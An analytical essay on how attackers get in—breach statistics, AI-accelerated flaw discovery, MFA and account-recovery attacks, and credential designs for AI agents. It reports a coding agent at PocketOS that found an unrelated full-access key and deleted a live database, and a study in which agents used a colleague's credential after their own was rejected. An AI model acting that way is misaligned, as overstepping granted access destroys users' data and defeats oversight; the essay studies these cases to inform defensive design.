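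Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in the categories. In 2026 Verizon added a category for "pretexting", which means inventing a story to talk someone into helping, often by phone, and moved some cases there that used to count as credential abuse. Without this change, the figure for credentials would have been 16 percent, so the change accounts for three of the nine percentage points of the fall.

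Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of cases from large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. In one such campaign in 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software and then emailed threats to many of the software's users. A single flaw can therefore add many breaches to the data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 breaches, or 20 percent, begin with a flaw. Adding 150 victims of one campaign that exploited a flaw raises the share to 350 of 1,150, or about 30 percent, even though the original 1,000 breaches are unchanged.

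Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts software flaws ahead of credential abuse in industries as different as manufacturing (38 percent to 11), education (34 to 8), finance (22 to 15) and healthcare (20 to 11).

### Why other investigators rank the routes differently

*Nowhere, man* (2026), from the security company Sophos, covers the same 12 months but has the opposite ranking. Sophos traced 67 percent of its cases to what it calls compromised identity and only 16 percent to software flaws. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers calendar year 2025, and its results are much closer to Verizon's.

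| | Verizon | Sophos | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | About 20,000 breaches | 661 cases | Over 500,000 hours of investigations |
| Software flaws | 31% | 16% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials, as each defines them | 13% | 42% | 9% |
| The same plus similar routes | 35% | 67% | 31% |

The last row applies roughly Sophos' definition of identity attacks to all three. Sophos counts guessed passwords, phishing, stolen tokens, abuse of trusted relationships, and credentials that attackers obtained by unknown means. Adding phishing and pretexting to Verizon's figure for credentials gives 35 percent, which is more than its figure for software flaws. Adding phone and email phishing, as well as break-ins through another company, to Mandiant's figure gives 31 percent, almost the same as its figure for flaws. These sums overstate the role of credentials, because some phishing emails install malware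 instead of collecting passwords.

Mandiant's 9 percent is low partly because the category typically covers only cases in which the first sign of the attacker is a login with valid credentials. A theft like the one at Drift would probably count as a third-party compromise, even though the thieves used valid tokens. In another 10 percent of Mandiant's cases, the attacker took over access that a different attacker had already gained, and that classification doesn't show how the first attacker got in.

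Definitions don't fully explain the difference, since even by roughly the same definition, identity attacks make up about twice as large a share of Sophos' cases as of Verizon's or Mandiant's. Sophos' client mix also contributes to the gap. In its sample, 84 percent of organizations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and MFA was missing or badly set up in 59 percent of cases, which matters because attackers have little reason to look for a software flaw when a password is enough. Sophos had also begun selling investigations by the hour, which raised the identity share by bringing in many small cases of hijacked email accounts.

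The share of break-ins caused by software flaws also depends heavily on the kind of system. SecurityWeek reported that in Mandiant's investigations of cloud break-ins, flaws accounted for 6 percent, phishing by phone for 23 percent and stolen credentials for 16 percent. This makes sense because a cloud provider fixes its own software for all its customers at once but leaves them to manage their own logins. Cancelling credentials should therefore prevent more break-ins at a small firm that keeps everything in the cloud than at a manufacturer with old servers exposed to the internet.

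Ransomware figures differ in the same way. Sophos traced 79 percent of ransomware attacks to compromised identities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware Attacks*. Verizon found that stolen credentials and software flaws each appeared in 39 percent of system-intrusion breaches, most of which involve ransomware.

### Why AI did not cause the 2025 figures

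Verizon's data end in October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, and software flaws had also led Mandiant's list for six years running. So the result is probably not the first sign of AI finding ways around the login.

A more likely cause is that organizations are slow to install updates that repair flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025 organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the listed flaws that Verizon's partners found on their systems, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organization also had more listed flaws to repair, 16 instead of 11.

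Sophos says nearly the opposite, that attackers have turned to identity because defenders "have gotten better at patching some things". Its own cases offer little support for this. Where Sophos could confirm which flaw an attacker used, the median attack came 322 days after the software's maker published a warning or an update. But there were only 52 such cases, and over two-thirds involved a single flaw in SonicWall's software.

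### What changed after Mythos

The evidence that AI is changing the balance comes from 2026. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that since Mythos Preview appeared in April, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By November 13, the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update.

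The monthly count rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on research by Google's threat analysts. The analysts also counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent, perhaps because of a different comparison period.

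Attackers therefore used well under 1 percent of the flaws disclosed. A raw count of flaws is a poor measure of danger, since many are hard to reach or give an attacker nothing useful. The flaws that AI finds are more worrying. Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's data allow remote code execution. An attacker can use such a flaw to run commands on someone else's computer from a distance, often without logging in.

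Google's analysts attributed most of the rise to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, and did not find a large number of new zero-days. Updates help attackers do this, because comparing the software before and after shows what its maker repaired. That comparison used to take an expert's time. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November Google described an attackers' AI tool built to analyze updates and produce working attacks from them.

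Attackers may not even need an update to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before the repair was public, when he knew only "roughly what it was about". Developers of open-source software usually keep a flaw quiet among themselves while they prepare a repair, which becomes risky if a rumor is enough for others to find it.

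### Days to attack, weeks to patch

Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of the flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Defenders are much slower. Verizon found that 60 to 70 percent of the listed flaws on organizations' systems were still open a week after detection, a share that had hardly changed in four years despite better tools and more pressure from regulators. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws.

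Mandiant found that the mean time from the release of an update to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In other words, attacks in 2025 began, on average, a week before there was an update to install. Yet Sophos' clients typically fell victim almost a year after an update came out. The figures differ because Mandiant measures the time to the first attack on anyone, while Sophos measures the time to the attack on a particular client. A few victims could not have patched in time, but many others had months to do so.

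Until defenders patch much faster, their delay matters more than the attackers' speed, as with leaked keys. At an organization that takes 43 days to patch, an attacker who is ready after a week has 36 days to get in, and one who is ready after a day has 42.

AI may make more difference by letting attackers target many more flaws and victims during those weeks. Verizon assumes that attackers can maintain only a limited number of attack programs at once, and warns that AI could make this assumption wrong.

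### Flaws as a substitute for credentials

In the invented example, the agents have usable credentials for 200 organizations. If they can also exploit flaws at 300 others, they can hit 500, and halving the credentials only cuts this to 400. The clean-up is still just as worthwhile, because it saves 100 organizations, the same number as without the flaws.

The result changes if some organizations can be breached either way. Let *C* be the number with usable credentials, *F* the number with exploitable flaws, *B* the number with both, and *K* the most organizations the attackers can hit. The attackers hit min(*C* + *F* − *B*, *K*) organizations. For the table, assume that *C* stays at 200 and *F* at 300, that *K* is large enough to cover every vulnerable organization, and that defenders fix half the problems at random.

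| Open both ways | Hit at first | After halving credentials | After halving flaws | After halving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 400 | 350 | 250 |
| 100 | 400 | 350 | 300 | 225 |
| 200 | 300 | 300 | 250 | 200 |

When 100 of the 400 organizations can be breached either way, halving the credentials protects 50 and halving the software flaws protects 100, but doing both protects 175. The combined effect is larger than the sum because an organization open to both routes is protected only when both are closed.

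Many companies that attackers entered through a software flaw may also have had a working password in circulation, so repairing the flaw alone might not have kept the attackers out. Verizon compared ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials and found that 73 percent had suffered a leak within the year. Some of those passwords were surely useless, though, and organizations that escaped ransomware may leak just as often.

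The agents' capacity also matters. If they could handle only 400 organizations, halving the credentials in the first row would not reduce the number attacked, because the attackers would still have 400 to target.

A share of break-ins is a poor measure of scarcity because attackers who can't use every opening choose the easiest. Verizon's 31 percent and 13 percent therefore partly reflect what attackers prefer. The figures show that flaws are a practical alternative to credentials at many organizations, but not how many organizations would have been safe if one route had been closed.

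A software flaw can remove the need for credentials when the flawed system itself holds the valuable data. The flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft that gives central access to a company's finances, operations or documents. An attacker who takes over a server running such software may not need to break into any other system. If the flaw is in a firewall or a minor web server, the attacker usually needs credentials to reach anything worth stealing.

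Access can also help attackers find new flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group says spies linked to China broke into companies in 2025 and targeted intellectual property that may have included source code. The spies could search that code for flaws to use against the companies' customers.

### Whether AI can repair flaws faster than attackers use them

Defenders reply that they can use AI to find flaws too. A software maker that repairs a flaw before release keeps it from every attacker, however skilled. If makers did this on a large enough scale, attackers would have to go back to credentials. In the example with no overlap, suppose repairs cut the number of organizations with exploitable flaws from 300 to 30. Attackers could then hit 230 organizations, and halving the credentials would cut that to 130, a reduction of 43 percent.

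Some evidence supports this. In July 2026 the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1 percent of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One of its researchers concluded that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. Google's figures fit that conclusion, since disclosures doubled during the year while exploitation grew somewhat less.

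I would not put much weight on the 1 percent, though.

Attackers don't report the flaws they find with AI, so the count consists largely of flaws that researchers disclosed. Attackers may also target some of those later, since most of the flaws under constant attack are old. Verizon found that nearly half of 991 listed flaws that attackers had recently tried to exploit were attacked almost every day, and four-fifths of those dated from before 2024.

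To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write an update, and every owner has to install it. AI has clearly sped up finding flaws, and it could also help with writing updates, which is slow. In Verizon's data, developers took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws of the most common kinds in their own code. Verizon expected AI to do well at suggesting fixes, but wanted more verifiable data.

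The third step is the hardest to speed up, because an update can break something and owners want to test it first. According to Hendrix and Faler, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws Mythos had found. They also point to a week of outages in November, at organizations including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, as a sign that hurried patching causes failures, though the link is only suggested for most of those outages. Lojo (2026), in *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027*, expects the backlog to get worse.

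Some equipment will never get an update. Between June and October 2025, Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 wireless modems that their maker no longer supported. Anyone on the internet could reach their management pages. Better repair tools won't help with these modems, so their owners have to replace or isolate them.

Whole classes of flaw do disappear, however. Sophos points out that attacks on Flash and Java, once routine, are "a thing of the past". Sophos presumably meant Java in web browsers, because researchers disclosed a major flaw in Java itself in November 2026. Programming languages that prevent memory-handling errors could bring a larger gain. Verizon found that 89 percent of organizations had to patch exploited flaws of that type, which programmers have understood for 30 years.

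### What the 2027 figures would have to show

Verizon's next report will not settle the matter because it will include only six or seven months after Mythos Preview, if it keeps to the same calendar and covers November 2025 to October 2026. The 2028 edition would be the first to cover a full year of such models.

A fall in the share of breaches that begin with software flaws would not be enough to show that repair is getting ahead of exploitation. Suppose flaws cause 300 breaches and stolen credentials cause 130. If credential breaches rise to 400 and flaw breaches stay at 300, the share for flaws falls from 70 percent to 43, even though nobody has repaired anything. The number of organizations breached through flaws would have to fall while the contributors and categories stayed the same from year to year.

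The median time to patch would also have to fall from 43 days to something closer to the week in which most exploitation now begins. If it stays at 43 days while the number of exploited flaws keeps rising, attackers will still be able to use flaws to bypass the login.

Even a clear fall in break-ins through software flaws would support only half of the case that credentials limit harm. Investigators would also need to compare similar organizations that patch equally well but protect their logins differently. Credentials would be limiting the harm if those with stronger logins suffered far fewer breaches in total, but if they suffered about as many, attackers would be getting in another way.

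## Logins for people: second factors, passkeys and help desks

Even if a company repaired every software flaw, it would still have to let staff log in and help those who lose a phone or forget a password. An attacker who can impersonate a staff member can get in without exploiting a software flaw. The third premise of the argument for credentials, that identity systems can refuse people who lack access, depends on how well those systems distinguish legitimate users from impostors.

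### Marks and Spencer, April 2025

Attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) on April 17, 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told Parliament that July that they got in through "sophisticated impersonation", which partly involved another company (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than just asking someone to change a password.

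Norman listed two-factor authentication and password controls among the defenses a company should have. But about 50,000 people, including contractors, work on M&S's systems, and an attacker has to fool only one of them. Norman thought a business of that size should assume that attackers can get in.

M&S noticed the intruders two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain them. It stopped selling clothes and homeware online, which cost about £10 million in profit a week. Norman put the total lost profit at £300 million before insurance and would not say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

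His estimate was close. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show that adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, even with £100 million of insurance money included. Without the insurance, profit would have fallen by about £310 million, though some of that fall may have had other causes. M&S also reported £131.3 million of costs related to the attack, which adjusted profit excludes.

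On July 10, 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 on suspicion of attacking M&S and two other retailers (National Crime Agency, 2025). *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) identifies two of them as Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, members of the hacking group Scattered Spider. In June 2026, both pleaded guilty to a 2024 attack on Transport for London, not to the M&S attack. They were sentenced to prison in July, according to *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

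Norman did not say what the impersonator asked for, so his testimony does not establish that a help desk reset anyone's login. Other cases show more clearly how attackers can bypass a strong login through account recovery, the process for restoring access to users who cannot log in.

### What each kind of login stops

A password proves only that the person logging in knows it, so anyone who guesses it, buys it or tricks the owner into typing it on a fake page can use it.

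A login code sent by text message stops someone who has only the password, because they would also need to read messages sent to the owner's phone number. But a phone company can move a number to another device, and criminals have learned how to get numbers moved. US prosecutors say Jubair helped run a group that stole logins from phone company employees, then sold a service that redirected a victim's calls and texts, including login codes.

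An app on the phone avoids this problem because it is tied to the device instead of the number. The app either shows a code or asks the owner to approve the login. Neither method protects her if she is on a fake login page that passes everything she types to the real site. She expects an approval request, so she accepts it, and the criminal is logged in.

When a user creates a passkey, her device makes a pair of keys, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a random number. She unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The browser checks the website's address before the device signs, so even a convincing fake page gets no signature.

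| Login method | Stops a guessed or leaked password? | Stops a hijacked phone number? | Stops a fake login page? | Stops a stolen session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | No | Not relevant | No | No |
| Password and text code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Password and app | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Passkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Microsoft's measurements

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared business accounts on Microsoft's login service with and without MFA between April and September 2022. All of its authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the service.

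Many victims never report a break-in, and Microsoft could not review every account, so a specialist team examined a sample of suspicious logins. The researchers estimated from random samples of accounts that the team had caught about 2.6 percent of all break-ins to accounts with MFA and 0.2 percent of those to accounts without it. They then scaled up the confirmed numbers accordingly.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
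|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated break-ins | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of all accounts | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

By this estimate, MFA lowered the risk by 99.22 percent, but much of the difference comes from the scaling. Confirmed break-ins were ten times as common without MFA, while estimated break-ins were about 120 times as common. If the reviewers caught the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would be closer to 90 percent. Organizations that turn on MFA may also be more careful in other ways.

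A second test in the same study avoids most of these problems. The researchers looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had a leaked password and had definitely tried to use it. MFA failed to stop them on about 113 accounts, or 1.44 percent. The failure rate was 1.66 percent for text codes and about 1 percent for Microsoft's app. The study did not test passkeys.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) repeats the claim that MFA can block over 99 percent of identity-based attacks. More than 97 percent of these attacks consist of guessing passwords in bulk, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. A defense that stopped only bulk guessing would therefore block over 97 percent of attacks, so MFA's high overall block rate doesn't show that it works as well against more sophisticated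 ones.

Extra login checks are less effective against targeted attacks. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which such checks stopped all automated attacks and 96 percent of bulk phishing, but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. AI could make this gap more important, since an agent can give thousands of victims the individual attention that criminals used to give only a few.

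### Adoption, and the passwords that remain

The login company Okta found that 70 percent of its business customers' users had MFA in January 2025. Only 14 percent used a method that resists fake login pages, up from 8.6 percent a year earlier (Liu, 2025, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*). In retail, only 52 percent had MFA. Companies that pay for a login service probably care more than most about login security, so the figures for all companies may well be lower.

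Passkeys are spreading fast among consumers. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) puts the number in use at 5 billion. The alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services. Of these, 75 percent had set up a passkey on at least some accounts. Of 1,400 decision-makers at larger organizations, 68 percent said their organization was deploying or testing passkeys for employees.

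The share of logins that use a passkey is a better guide to adoption than the share of people who have one, because someone with one passkey may have fifty other accounts without one. At the companies in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 36 percent of accounts had a passkey, but only 26 percent of logins used one.

In Liu's data, 93 percent of users still logged in with a password at least some of the time, and Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* describes passkeys and passwords as "widely used in parallel". If an account accepts either a passkey or a password with a text code, an attacker will choose the password and text code. In the invented example with 200 organizations, adding passkeys puts none of them out of the attackers' reach until they also switch off the weaker logins.

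### Stolen sessions

None of these methods helps once an infostealer has copied the session token from a logged-in browser. A fake page that relays a login can also capture the token.

Token theft and other advanced methods together make up under 3 percent of identity attacks, according to SOCRadar's summary of Microsoft's 2025 data. But that is a share of attempts, and almost all guessed passwords are wrong, so token theft could cause far more than 3 percent of successful break-ins.

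Websites can make stolen tokens much less useful by tying each session to a device. The browser creates a private key inside the computer's security chip, from which it can't be extracted. The website issues tokens that last only a few minutes, and renews them only when the browser signs the request with that key. A thief who copies the token to another computer loses access at the next renewal. He can still act through the victim's computer while his malware is running there, but having to stay on it gives security software more chance to catch him.

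Neither passkeys nor device-bound sessions stop a user from approving a login for someone else's device. A television without a keyboard often shows a code that the owner enters on a website to log it in. Criminals start such a login themselves and persuade the victim to enter the code. Even if she uses her passkey on the real website, the login goes to their device. Microsoft saw early signs of this method in the first quarter of 2026, though not yet on the scale of ordinary phishing.

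### Storm-2949

In May 2026 Microsoft described a data theft by a group it calls Storm-2949. The theft began with a feature that let the victim's employees reset their own passwords, without calling the help desk, by confirming the request with their second factor. Microsoft thinks the attackers started a reset in an employee's name, probably posed as IT support, and persuaded the employee to approve the prompts.

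The approval let the attackers set a new password and delete the employee's phone number, email address and app from the account. They then registered their own phone. The account still required MFA, which the employee could no longer complete.

The attackers did this to several people, including IT staff and senior managers. They downloaded thousands of files from the accounts and looked especially for documents about remote access. Different employees could open different folders, so each extra account gave the attackers more to steal.

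Some of the employees also had broad rights over the company's cloud systems. One was the owner of a store of secrets for the company's main application. In four minutes the attackers changed the store's access settings and read dozens of secrets, including database logins. They apparently used some of these to enter the application, where they changed the password and began copying data. They also changed firewall rules to reach a database and copied files from cloud storage over several days.

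Although the company's employees had more access than they needed, narrow permissions stopped the attackers in two places. They tried to add their own credential to one of the company's applications, but the account they were using lacked permission. That credential would have kept working after the employees recovered their accounts. Later they took over a server and tried to use its machine identity to read the company's store of secrets, but the server did not have permission either.

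Passkeys would not have helped much if the reset process had still accepted a prompt on a phone. An account is only as safe as its easiest way in, and attackers can get in through recovery. Suppose attackers who target an account succeed through the login 1 percent of the time and through recovery 2 percent of the time, for a total of about 3 percent. Cutting successful attacks through the login by a factor of ten reduces the total to 2.1 percent. Halving those through recovery reduces it to 2 percent, probably for less money.

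### Recovery by telephone and by chatbot

Help desks have the same weakness. Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline* describes a case documented by the US health department, in which a caller to a health system posed as an employee who handled payments. He gave the last four digits of her Social Security number and her staff ID, and said her phone was broken. The help desk registered a new device as her second factor, and the attackers used it to redirect payments.

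The caller needed facts about the employee, which years of data breaches have made easy to get, but no step required a fake voice. The department warned that AI voice impersonation makes these checks even harder, and recommended calling the employee back. A callback works because it tests whether the caller controls a number already on file, but it fails if the attacker has hijacked that number.

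Software that replaces a help desk can have the same problem. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool run by Instagram's owner, Meta. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the tool did not check whether the email address a person supplied belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on April 17, and Meta discovered it on May 31.

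The Obama White House's Instagram account was briefly among the victims, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted there, compared chatbots with human support staff, who are eager to help and can be talked into things. Meta blamed a bug in separate code and said the AI tool had worked as intended. If Meta is right, the attackers didn't have to persuade the chatbot of anything. The mistake was to allow password resets through a conversation without a fixed check on the address, and making the chatbot harder to persuade would be a poor substitute for that check.

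The attackers could get into only accounts that had no second factor. At the company Storm-2949 attacked, the second factor did not protect accounts because the reset process could replace it. So a second factor can make up for careless password recovery, as long as the same process cannot also remove the second factor.

### Proving who someone is in the first place

When a user has lost every means of proving that an account is hers, the service has to establish her identity again, much as it would for a new customer. In a typical remote check, she submits a photo of an identity document and a short video of her face. Software checks whether the document is genuine, whether its photo matches the face in the video, and whether a live person is in front of the camera.

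Attackers can use AI against each of these judgments. It can produce an image of a document, put another person's face on a video, or generate a video that the attacker feeds to the software in place of the camera's picture. The North Korean workers who put their own faces on stolen documents needed only the first of these. Even a check that caught every fake would not stop criminals who, like the one Anthropic described, trick real people into completing it for them.

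The current US government standard, NIST SP 800-63-4, published in 2025, reflects these risks. Remote identity checks must include defenses against forged media and against video that does not come from the camera. For the highest level of identity assurance, the applicant must meet trained staff in person. For logins, services at the middle of three security levels must offer at least one method that resists fake login pages, and services at the highest level must accept only such methods. The standard also sets rules for account recovery and requires services to notify the account's owner of a recovery, which would give a victim some chance to react before the thief has finished.

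The European Union is trying to make repeated document checks unnecessary. A regulation adopted in 2024 gave every member state until the end of 2026 to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet, an app that holds credentials backed by the state. A service could then verify a signature from the wallet instead of judging a photo of a passport, so a realistic fake image would not get an attacker through. But the wallet is on a phone, and a lost phone is one of the main reasons people need account recovery, so they would have to recover the wallet first. This would move the hardest check from thousands of companies to a national authority, which can ask people to come to an office.

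### What stricter checks cost

Meyer and colleagues note that the extra effort MFA requires can discourage people from using it and lead to more lockouts. Stricter account recovery makes those lockouts last longer. Because impostors are rare, most people a check turns away are likely to be genuine users.

Suppose a company gets 10,000 recovery requests a year, 10 of them from impostors, and its identity check catches 90 percent of impostors but wrongly rejects 3 percent of real employees. It stops 9 impostors and turns away about 300 employees, who still need to get back to work. If the company lets them in through an easier process, the 9 impostors can try that too.

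Passkeys can reduce the load on help desks because fewer logins fail. The FIDO Alliance reports that 93 percent of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63 percent for other methods, and that help desks handled 81 percent fewer login problems. These figures come from a few early adopters chosen by the Alliance, which has an interest in the result. If they hold up more widely, help desks could spend more time on each remaining request.

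Remote identity checks also create problems for consumers. People without a recent smartphone or a valid identity document may be unable to pass one, and they are often the people who most need access to benefits or health care. A company that stores passport scans and face videos also gives attackers more to steal, and a person can't replace their face after a breach as they would a password. The EU's digital identity wallets are meant to limit this risk by letting a person prove one fact, such as being over 18, without handing over the whole document.

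Employers can verify someone who has lost access more easily than Instagram can, because they know their staff and can often meet them. They can also reserve the strictest process for workers with powerful permissions. If 500 of a company's 50,000 workers hold such permissions and each loses access once a year, requiring them to appear in person, or before a manager who knows them, means about two visits per working day. A callback could be enough for the other 49,500. The stricter rule would have made the IT staff and senior managers whom Storm-2949 targeted harder to impersonate than their colleagues.

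## Credentials for AI agents: delegation, limits and revocation

An AI agent works with whatever keys somebody has given it or left where it can find them. It can't prove its identity in person, as an employee who has lost her login can. On April 24, 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent found a key and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

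### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and erased PocketOS's backups as well as its live data, because both were stored on that volume.

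Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Models' explanations of their own past actions are not very reliable, but this one fits the events.

The next day, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

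Crane had created PocketOS's key, which covered the whole account, to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could delete a database. He blamed Railway for giving every key full permissions. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

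One of those narrower keys might not have helped. The job only needed permission to change domains, but the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a key works, not what it can do there. A key for the project with the live website could presumably still have deleted that project's database.

On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that deletions by programs would be reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already were. This protects customers no matter how much access a key gives, and it also covers people's mistakes, but it does not prevent data theft.

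### From approval to revocation

A safer way to give an agent the job of changing a domain has four steps.

1. A person asks the agent to connect a new web address to the site and approves the permissions it needs.
2. A service that issues credentials checks which agent is asking and gives it a token. The token names both the person and the agent, covers only that web address and expires after, say, 15 minutes.
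3. The agent sends the token with each request. The hosting company checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it allows this action. It would refuse a request to delete a database.
4. When the agent finishes, the service revokes the token, even if it has minutes left.

An agent's token needs to name both the agent and the person it acts for, because the agent should be able to do only things that the task requires and that the person is allowed to do. If the token named only the person, a deletion that the agent chose would be recorded as hers. A junior employee could also use a powerful agent to do things her own account forbids if the token named only the agent.

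Approving the right permissions is hard because the user states a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, so the user may not know in advance what the agent will need (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). In their example, an agent prepares a report from approved records. It might process the records itself or send them to an outside service. It then asks a second agent to review the draft and sends the result to someone outside the organization. Permission to read the records does not cover any of the other steps.

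If its permissions are too narrow, an agent gets stuck and may look for another credential, as the one at PocketOS did. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three models in a similar situation. In simulated continuations of 100 real programming sessions, a service rejected the agent's own credential, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. In some sessions the agent never came across it, so the rate among agents that did must be higher. One agent switched to the colleague's account after reasoning that "switching accounts might be risky".

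A company that introduces narrow tokens therefore also has to find and cancel the broad old keys on its developers' machines.

### Four designs

OAuth, the system behind Drift's tokens, works well when one program acts for one person, but less well when agents pass work to one another. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) give the example of a developer's coding agent that hands part of a job to a ticketing agent, which then needs its own token. Extensions to OAuth let a token name the agent as well as the user, and let an agent exchange one token for another. But only the issuing server can narrow the permissions, and Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that the new token carries no record of the original chain of approvals.

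SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, replaces stored keys with certificates. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use it. A server checks the running program and its machine, then issues a short-lived certificate that renews automatically. A thief who searches the program's files therefore finds no long-lived key. But the certificate only identifies the program, so another system has to decide what the program may do.

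A third design uses tokens that an agent can narrow but not widen. Suppose an agent has a token that lets it read and edit a project's files and spend up to $100 before 5 p.m. Before passing the token to a second agent for research, it adds a signed note that only allows reading files and spending up to $10 before 3 p.m. The second agent can add further limits before passing the token on, but if it removes one, the signatures no longer match. Neither agent has to contact the issuer. In macaroons, an early version of this design, services checked tokens with the same secret that created them, so any service that could check a token could also forge one. Newer versions avoid this by using public keys.

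In the last design, the agent never receives the key, so it can't leak it. The agent requests an operation from an intermediary, which checks that someone has approved the operation and then uses the key to carry it out.

| Design | What it establishes | Who can narrow permissions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with extensions | A person approved these actions | The issuing server | Long chains of agents |
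| SPIFFE certificates | Which program is asking | Nobody, as it carries none | Needs a separate system for permissions |
| Narrowing tokens | What each agent in a chain may do | Any agent holding the token | No common standard between companies |
| Intermediary | An approval covers this operation | The intermediary | Many secrets in one place |

A company can combine these designs, for example by using a SPIFFE certificate to decide which programs may request an OAuth token.

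Keeping many secrets in one place is dangerous, as a breach at Railway shows. An intruder got into its systems on October 20, 2026, and its engineers noticed six and a half hours after the first exploit. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, say that the intruder decrypted stored settings from at most 1.85 percent of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. TechRadar (2026) reported that the attackers used a zero-day to stage the attack and stole customers' keys to AI and cloud services, which led to about $740,000 of unauthorized AI use. Railway's store supplied secrets to customers' own programs, so it was not an intermediary of the kind described here, but an intermediary would be just as attractive a target.

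### What the tests measured

The extra checks take little time. Prakash built AIP, a system of narrowing tokens, and tested it on a job that several agents did together. The checks added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, and each hand-off made the token 340 to 380 bytes longer.

AIP also rejected all 600 simulated attacks, which fell into six categories. Repeating an attack adds little evidence, though, because a signature check normally gives the same result every time. Prakash was also testing a system he had designed himself.

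*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on controlling what agents can do. One describes a system that checks every action against a policy before the agent can carry it out. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 percent to zero, provided they had not compromised the checking system. A policy that blocked everything would also reduce the rate to zero, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much legitimate work the policy allowed.

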